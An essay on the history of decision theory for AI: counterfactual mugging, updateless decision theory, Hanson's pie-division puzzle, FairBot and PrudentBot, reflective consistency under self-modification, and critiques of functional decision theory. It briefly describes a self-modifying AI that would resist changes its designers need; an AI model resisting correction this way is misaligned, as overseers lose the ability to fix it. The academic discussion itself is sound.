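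Some readers looked for a reason to pay that didn't require ignoring the result of the coin flip. If Omega predicts you by running a simulation, you may be the simulation, and paying would win the real you a million dollars. Using the figures in Yudkowsky's post, one reader calculated that you should pay if the chance that you are simulated is more than 1 in 1,001. Another reader replied with a case in which Omega asks for $101 on heads, pays $100 on tails and runs two simulations of you. You would then put the chance of being simulated at two thirds and pay, because 2 × $100 is more than $101. Yet a policy of paying loses 50 cents per game on average. The argument goes wrong here because it counts the $100 prize twice, once for each simulation. It also depends on Omega simulating you, and Omega might be able to predict you without doing so.

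The day after Yudkowsky's post, a reader called MBlume asked where the probability of 0.5 should come from. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, Omega looks at a marble in an urn instead of flipping a coin, and the possible gain and loss are equal. You have spent years investigating the marble's colour, your estimate has risen and fallen, and other people have been running a prediction market on it. An agent that sets aside its latest information has to go back to some earlier estimate, and with equal stakes the choice of estimate decides whether it pays.

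One commenter replied that people had reached the answer "pay" by checking which of two options was reflectively consistent, and that they had no formula an agent could maximise. Another said an AI designer would want such a formula because, without one, it would be hard to predict how a self-modifying AI would change its own decision procedure, and a rival might trick the AI into destroying itself with a clever offer of this type.

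### Wei Dai's answer

Dai supplied such a formula on 13 August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He described an AI's decision algorithm as a program S that receives an input X, containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S. Since the AI may not know which program its world is, it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they could run. For each possible Y, it works out how each candidate would run if S returned Y on input X, then picks the Y with the highest expected utility.

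An ordinary Bayesian agent first deletes the worlds its observations rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent skips this step, which is why the theory is called updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent keeps every world that its output affects, even one it knows it is not in, and can ignore the rest.

Dai wrote out Nesov's problem as a short program, with heads as the losing side:

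1. The AI starts with $100, and the coin has an even chance of landing either way.
2. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100".
3. On tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

If the prediction is reliable, the AI ends up with these balances:

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Expected balance |
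|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An AI that receives the input "heads" can tell that it is on the losing side. But it is choosing what S returns on "heads", and the program uses that value whether the coin lands heads or tails. The AI therefore compares $5,050 with $100, and pays. TDT compares only the two balances on heads, and refuses. On these figures, paying is better if Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

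A UDT agent can still respond to evidence, because S can return different outputs for different inputs. Dai showed this with an urn of five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls out one by one, the AI has to give the probability that the next one will be red, and it scores more for accurate predictions. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls left, so the AI says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Bayesian updating would give the same answers, but the AI reaches them by choosing the policy with the best average score.

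Yudkowsky told Dai that he might have solved one of the open problems, "with consequences that currently seem highly startling". In his example, if a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a vast number of copies wake up in green rooms. An agent that uses Dai's rule and wakes up in a red room would act as if the chance of tails were still 50%, although it seems natural to be almost certain of tails, since on heads nearly all the copies see green. Yudkowsky called this a huge bullet to bite, but thought he might have to accept it unless somebody found a simpler algorithm that also paid Omega.

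Dai credited Nesov with both the problem and the idea of not updating, and claimed only to have explained the solution more clearly. Six days later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of the problems.

Dai said that his proposal had huge gaps, and he named two. One was logical uncertainty. The AI has to judge whether Omega's prediction will match its own output, and Dai simply assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this. The other was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. People care about things like money and other people, but a program has no labels showing where these are.

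UDT also does not specify how much weight the AI should give to each program on its list. No-mega and MBlume's marble are both questions about those weights. Dai's rule specifies only what an agent should do with the weights once it has them, which is enough to solve Nesov's problem, where the coin is stipulated to be fair.

### Ten agents and a pie

The economist Robin Hanson gave Yudkowsky the second problem at a meetup. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, so any six of them can decide who gets what. Suppose agents 1 to 6 agree to take a sixth each. Agents 1 and 2 can do better by offering half the pie to the four agents who were left out and keeping a quarter each. Two of the agents who accepted that offer can then do better by joining the four who have just lost their shares.

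| | Agents 1–2 | Agents 3–6 | Agents 7–8 | Agents 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coalition | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 | 0 |
| Second coalition | 1/4 each | 0 | 1/8 each | 1/8 each |
| Third coalition | 0 | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 |

Each change makes six agents better off, and the process can go on forever. Under any division, even an equal one, somebody has a slice that the other nine can vote to take and share among themselves.

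Hanson used the puzzle to argue that a constitution could protect humans who shared a society with AIs. If the AIs conspired to cut the humans out, another group could offer a majority a better deal, a third could beat that offer, and so on. The AIs would foresee the chaos and leave the constitution alone. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this argument. He expected ideal agents to find a way to cooperate, and wanted a formal theory proving that they would shed the old constitution "like used snakeskin".

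A weakness in Hanson's argument is that the constitution is also a division of the pie, so a majority can vote for something better. If instability stops the AIs from settling on a replacement, it should also stop them from settling on the constitution. Something else, such as the damage a fight would cause, would have to keep the constitution in place. One reader similarly argued that the instability would also bring down the constitution, though less predictably.

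Readers pointed out that game theorists already knew the problem. The "core" of a game is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members, and in this game the core is empty. Voting theorists call the same pattern majority cycling. The reader who identified it added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

Others proposed ways to stop the cycle. One considered a three-player version, in which the players could still outbid one another forever, and suggested that they would settle on equal shares if delay hurt them or somebody might end the bargaining without warning. Another replied that in standard bargaining models, where players take turns making offers and prefer to get their share sooner, the more patient player may get more. A third proposed a coalition whose members promised to replace any defector with an outsider, at a share slightly above a sixth.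 All these proposals change the game by adding penalties for delay, deadlines or promises. None establishes what ideal agents should do in the game Hanson described, and neither does UDT, since an agent can't choose the best policy until it knows how the others will respond.

### When each choice depends on the other

The third problem appears even in the prisoner's dilemma. A TDT agent should cooperate only when the other player will cooperate if and only if the agent does. Expecting the other player to cooperate isn't enough, because if that player would cooperate no matter what, the agent scores more by defecting. But the other player needs the same condition to hold, so each player's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, and neither has a starting point for its reasoning.

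Symmetry avoids the regress when both players apply the same reasoning to the same problem. Their moves must match, as those of two exact copies would, so both cooperate.

A reader objected that if players could reason from symmetry, they didn't need TDT to solve the prisoner's dilemma. The reply was that anyone can prove that two computations have the same output, but an agent also needs a decision theory that lets it use that proof when it chooses. Causal decision theory doesn't, because neither player's act causes the other's.

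Yudkowsky said his theory worked only when he could treat the other agents' decisions as a function of his own choice. In Newcomb's problem that function is given in the story, and in the prisoner's dilemma it follows from symmetry. He had no method for many agents with different options and goals, each trying to respond to the others' responses. One reader worried that a fully general method would have to solve the halting problem, since no program can decide whether any given program will ever stop. Others answered that particular cases may still be easy to decide. A reader who had already written a self-referencing program for the symmetric case thought the real difficulty in other cases was agreeing on a fair division. He believed the same approach would work if everyone accepted some procedure as fair.

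### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky and five co-authors made progress on the regress at a workshop in 2013. Their paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), studied programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program could cooperate safely by checking whether its opponent's code was identical to its own. If both players use this program, neither gains by switching to another, which is called a program equilibrium. But adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Two programs that try to simulate each other instead fall into the same regress and run forever.

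Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. It is hard to guess what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, settles the matter. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

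1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If the statement is provable, each FairBot has a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2, because it follows from the way FairBot works.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

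The two programs don't need identical code. They can be written in different languages and even use somewhat different axioms. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot falls short of Yudkowsky's condition in one respect, because it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. The researchers thought this was a real fault and illustrated it with a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put you in hospital, but you wouldn't repay it by infecting your friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators. The extra test is necessary, because the researchers proved that no program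 of this type can cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it checks only how opponents act toward it.

These programs show that players can cooperate without identical code, but the setting is artificial because players rarely have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code. The search for a proof could also take impossibly long, a problem the 2016 paper partly addressed by extending the result to programs with limited computing resources. FairBot remains a standard example, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses it to derive a program equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma.

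The method also does not show, in general, which program an agent should be. For any two programs of this type that behave differently, a third will cooperate with one and defect against the other, so none does best against every opponent. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which outcome to choose. Barasz and colleagues listed this bargaining problem as open, along with a smaller version of Hanson's pie in which three agents who can read one another's code must divide a prize by majority agreement.

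## Whether a self-modifying AI would keep the theory

An AI that can rewrite its own code can change how it makes decisions, so a designer who gives it TDT needs to know whether it will keep TDT. Yudkowsky thought it would, within limits. On the day he published his summary, Wei Dai replied with a game in which a TDT agent seems to do better by turning itself into a CDT agent.

### The claim and its limits

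*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* claims that TDT is reflectively consistent on problems where your payoff depends on the type of decision you make, but not on the algorithm you use to make it. It also claims that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would become a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT". Both claims come from a list of topics that Yudkowsky said he was skipping, so the post doesn't include the arguments for them.

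Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but a problem in which a being pays a million dollars to every agent running CDT does not. Such a being could make any theory lose by paying the followers of a different one.

The condition doesn't exclude every problem that TDT gets wrong. Omega's bet on a coin that has already landed also rewards a type of decision, but a TDT agent that expected many such bets would rewrite itself to pay. Nesov pointed out in the comments that TDT agents would move towards an updateless theory for the same reason that CDT agents would move towards TDT. The claim must therefore also exclude cases where the agent has learned something that its choice cannot change. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in the summary that TDT did not solve the open problems he had listed in July.

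### Why the CDT agent ends up crippled

Yudkowsky explains the word "crippled" with a 7 a.m. example in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 will take one box if Omega examines its code at 8, but both if Omega examined it at 6. A TDT agent would take one box in either case.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, showed how this weakness could harm an AI. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They began with a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after it is copied, it does not rewrite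 itself, and it defects. Its preferences are the same at both times, but after the copying it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own.

In their blackmail example, a researcher who predicts AI systems very well has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If the researcher could work out from the original code that the AI would do this, he would not release the virus.

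A CDT agent doesn't make the change. It reasons that the researcher is studying the old code, which it can no longer affect, and that if the virus arrives anyway, paying will be cheaper than refusing. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to stop someone else from installing the fix, since it thinks the fix would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Anyone with an old copy of the code can exploit such an agent, so a designer can't rely on a CDT agent to repair itself.

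Drescher noticed that people are in a similar position when they consider adopting TDT or building it into an AI. To adopt it fully, they would have to accept that it was the best choice even if a predictor had examined them before they heard of TDT.

### Dai's three-player game

Dai's comment of 19 August 2009 describes a game with three players. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, so neither cares how well the other does. The third player is an AI that you design. Omega's AIs read its source code, and then Omega picks two of the three players at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

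Suppose you submit a CDT agent, which will defect. Each of Omega's AIs knows that its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent or your CDT agent. If it cooperates, the other TDT agent will cooperate and yours won't, so it expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0, or 2.5. If it defects, either opponent will defect too, and it will get 1. So it cooperates, and your AI scores 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a TDT agent instead, all three players cooperate and yours scores 5.

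| You submit | Your AI's score when it plays | Average score of each of Omega's AIs when it plays |
|---|---|---|
| A CDT agent | 6 | 2.5 |
| A TDT agent | 5 | 5 |

Followers of CDT and TDT should both submit the CDT agent. Giving Omega's AIs the code physically causes their response, so the two theories agree about the consequences.

Dai then considered a version without a designer, in which you play the game yourself and can rewrite yourself first. He argued that if you cared enough about the payoffs, you would replace TDT with a theory that defects. Omega's AIs can't modify themselves, so your decision to change wouldn't mean that they changed too. Dai concluded that TDT was not reflectively consistent, but asked whether his example fell outside the class of problems that Yudkowsky had specified.

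### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky thought that Dai's game broke the condition. He said that a TDT agent responds both to your move and to how your move depends on its own, so agents with different algorithms face different payoffs. He still called the game "an interesting dilemma". This defence saves the claim but makes it less useful, because AIs that can read one another's code will often respond to how the others reason.

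Yudkowsky also doubted that TDT agents would be so easy to exploit. They might decide to defect whenever you submit a CDT agent, to give you a reason to submit a TDT agent. Dai replied that the game would then have at least two stable outcomes, and asked how to choose between them. He changed the rules so that Omega builds its AIs after you design yours and never tells them you exist. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs might infer that you exist. In his view, the decision to defect was really yours, because you chose a CDT agent expecting TDT agents to cooperate with it. He argued that anyone who reasons like this about the others' response is already using TDT, and can't assume that their own choice comes before that response.

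Dai granted that the new rules made his example less convincing, and tried another version. In this one, Omega's AIs read your code and move first, and you see their move before choosing yours. They know that a CDT agent will defect whatever they do, and they cooperate anyway for the sake of their games against each other. Dai thought that a TDT agent would turn itself into a CDT agent before playing. Yudkowsky said this should never happen, since anything that made it want to become a CDT agent should simply make it defect. He wrote that he would be "in trouble" if somebody could break this rule without making the payoff depend on the algorithm itself.

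Dai thought that if the agent rewrote itself, it would look exactly like one that had always run CDT, so Omega's AIs couldn't single it out for punishment. Defecting alone would not give it this protection. Nesov objected that the AIs could still suspect a disguise, and that the disguise would protect agents less as more of them adopted it.

Another reader gave an example in which a CDT agent arises without anyone choosing it. In a large population of TDT agents, a random mutation makes one child, Bob, run CDT. Bob plays many prisoner's dilemmas against neighbours who can't tell him from a TDT agent. He will do better than a TDT child in the same position, and threats can't deter a mutation. The reader asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. Yudkowsky had already suggested that TDT agents might all start defecting once there were enough defectors, although he was very unsure of this.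 With Dai's payoffs, cooperating is worth 5 times the probability that the opponent is a TDT agent, and defecting is worth 1, so TDT agents would go on cooperating until more than four in five of their opponents were Bobs.

Yudkowsky compared an agent like Bob to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard may outscore a TDT agent, but that doesn't make it more rational, and it can't adapt to a different game. He used this argument cautiously because a piece of cardboard marked "only take box B" also outscores a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. He thought the important question was who had written on the cardboard and why. That is a good reply when a designer submits the CDT agent, but not against Bob.

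Yudkowsky eventually conceded that if a small group looked just like a larger group but reasoned independently of it, the small group's members might do best by defecting regardless of what the larger group did. He added that this worked only if the small group somehow got to decide first "logically", and he called his theory's incompleteness on this subject "the real key issue here".

### Who decides first?

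In ordinary game theory, players often reason backwards from the last move in time. This method fails for agents that respond to predictions, because one agent can react to a choice that another hasn't made yet. Dai suggested ordering decisions by who can simulate whom. If Alice can simulate Bob but Bob can't simulate Alice, Bob's decision comes first. He can choose knowing that she will respond to his choice, which she has to take as given.

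Alice may be worse off for being able to simulate Bob. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window and Alice knows this, she has to swerve. An opponent who always decided first could force her to swerve every time. Yudkowsky thought that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, since it could always use less of what it had. Both players would want to decide first, and he took this as a sign that neither would and that no fixed order existed.

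Yudkowsky asked for cases where deciding second was an advantage, and readers gave several. A general gains by knowing the enemy's plan, a buyer may want the seller to name a price first, and in rock-paper-scissors a player who can predict the other always wins. Better prediction can therefore help or hurt a player, depending on the game.

Dai argued that a TDT agent can't safely choose to use less computing power, because similar opponents may make the same choice or may distrust an agent that can't simulate them. But an agent that really has little computing power, and whose opponent knows this, seems to gain the advantage of deciding first. Dai asked why TDT should produce such "stupid winners". Yudkowsky replied that nobody had shown to his satisfaction that it did. He thought computing power was a distraction, since TDT needs very little of it once somebody has described a simple problem.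 An agent with too little computing power to model its opponent's reasoning couldn't use TDT at all.

Yudkowsky also thought that agents could choose which pressures to respond to. An agent that gives in to threats encourages others to make them, so it should ignore most threats and respond to offers that it wants others to make. For example, it might decide in advance to refuse a ransom even if the blackmailer had committed to destroying the universe, but accept a fair trade of silver for gold. This is a policy for one player, and he had no general method for predicting what happens when both players adopt such policies.

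Dai found a related problem in his own theory. Two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first completely. Once the second player knows the first player's move, it may no longer see any connection between that move and its own, and so defect. If the first player expects this, it defects too. Whether this happens in UDT depends on how the agent reasons about mathematics, which Dai had left unspecified. He added the case to his "pile of unsolved problems".

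The problem remained in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein described a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and an agent running UDT each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it predicts people very well, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could cost an agent money.

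### What it meant for building AI

In the comments on the July post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, a reader doubted that people could assume others would decide as they did, but allowed that the reasoning might work for software proved correct. Yudkowsky replied that this was "primarily a theory for AIs dealing with other AIs". He thought it might apply to people if they had the same training in rationality, or if they could put a probability on the others having it.

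Dai concluded from his game that, although CDT agents would do badly in Newcomb's problem unless they changed themselves, people who weren't already TDT agents might not want to become them or build them. Yudkowsky answered that the designers' decision might not be independent of other designers' decisions. If distant civilisations are asking the same question for the same reasons, one that builds an AI to exploit TDT agents should expect others to do the same. He wondered whether designers could give up independence from other agents but never regain it. If so, they should avoid building an AI whose choices were tied to those of more agents than their own already were.

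Yudkowsky did not recommend acting on any of this. He compared some of the ideas to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, and said that many were things he would never try in real life with his current understanding. An unproved idea about who decides first could lead two powerful AIs to commit to incompatible threats, with no way for either to back down.

Soares and Fallenstein considered what to do if researchers built such an AI before solving decision theory. Designers could ask the AI to work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think. But they would already have to trust its decisions enough to give it this task, and a CDT agent would resist some of the changes it needed.

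They also tried to define UDT without a causal graph, by having the agent search for proofs that a given policy leads to a given outcome. This method can go wrong when it evaluates a program that always makes the same choice. If the program always picks "low", you can prove anything about what follows from its picking "medium", including that this gives the best result. They still lacked a satisfactory account of what would happen if a fixed program produced an output it doesn't produce.

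### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented a successor to TDT called functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best result. They reported that FDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the smoking lesion problem and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (March 2017) presented FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory.

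Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended that it accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He later published an edited version of his report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, in which he wrote that the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in a leading journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*.

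Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nobody will blackmail you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replied that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

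His complaint about the mathematics was harder to dismiss. FDT requires working out what would happen if a function gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like working out what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. Mathematicians who suppose something false normally accept every contradiction that follows from it, so any output would lead to any result. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this as the main open question for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein had run into the same difficulty with proofs.

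Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, as Yudkowsky had in 2009. They held that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the given dilemma. Schwarz objected that a causal theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He accepted that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, but argued that a designer could get much the same benefits from a CDT agent that cared about others and took pride in resisting blackmail. That agent would cooperate with its twin but still take both boxes.

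### The bomb and the replies to it

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated you and put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. She has explained this in a note. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. MacAskill argued that under functional decision theory you should take the left-hand box, despite the bomb, because if your decision function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there.

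*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, denies that you would knowingly be choosing death. The simulated you saw the same note, so you can't tell whether you are real or simulated, and if you are the simulation, going left saves the real you $100. A commenter asked what would happen if the predictor had analysed your brain instead of running a conscious simulation. FDT would still seem to recommend going left, but you would have no reason to think you were a simulation. In 2009, some of Nesov's readers had defended paying Omega in the same way, and their defence had the same weakness.

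Other commenters objected to the example itself. They argued that an agent could do the opposite of whatever the note predicted, so a predictor who always left an honest note would often be wrong. One commenter therefore compared policies that covered every note the agent might see. He found that FDT recommends going right on most assumptions about when the predictor leaves a note and how often the note is true. This is a reasonable correction to MacAskill's description, but the underlying disagreement remains. Another commenter defended taking the bomb, arguing that people who would take it almost never face one.

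In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT gives no definite advice unless the predictor runs an exact copy of your algorithm. He repeated MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and leaves it out whenever ours does. The two machines run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country and different ones if it doesn't, and nothing in the machines themselves determines which is the case. This is a problem for the theory because Yudkowsky began with an example of two calculators that obviously did the same sum.

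Bentham's Bulldog also imagined two predictors who always make the same predictions, one by checking for a gene and the other by running a simulation. FDT says to take both boxes from the gene checker and one box from the simulator, although the method never changes what is in the boxes. CDT and EDT avoid this oddity because each gives the same advice in both cases. By his count, no academic decision theorists accept FDT, since he had learned that even Levinstein does not. He added that decision theories are theories of what it is rational to do, "not of how to program an AI".

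*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to his post, leaves the mathematical objection to specialists and defends the restriction to fair problems. For every being that gives a million dollars to CDT agents, you can imagine another that gives it to FDT agents. The two cases cancel out if you give them equal weight, which leaves the problems in which only decisions matter. A commenter answered, as Schwarz had, that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair to anyone who picks the more useful option. Another suggested that CDT judges a single act while FDT judges an algorithm across all the situations it might face, so the two sides were answering different questions.

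The reply also uses Parfit's hitchhiker as a realistic case in which FDT wins, since people constantly reveal what kind of person they are. But one commenter pointed out that a human driver who reads your face isn't running your algorithm, and concluded that an FDT agent wouldn't pay the driver.
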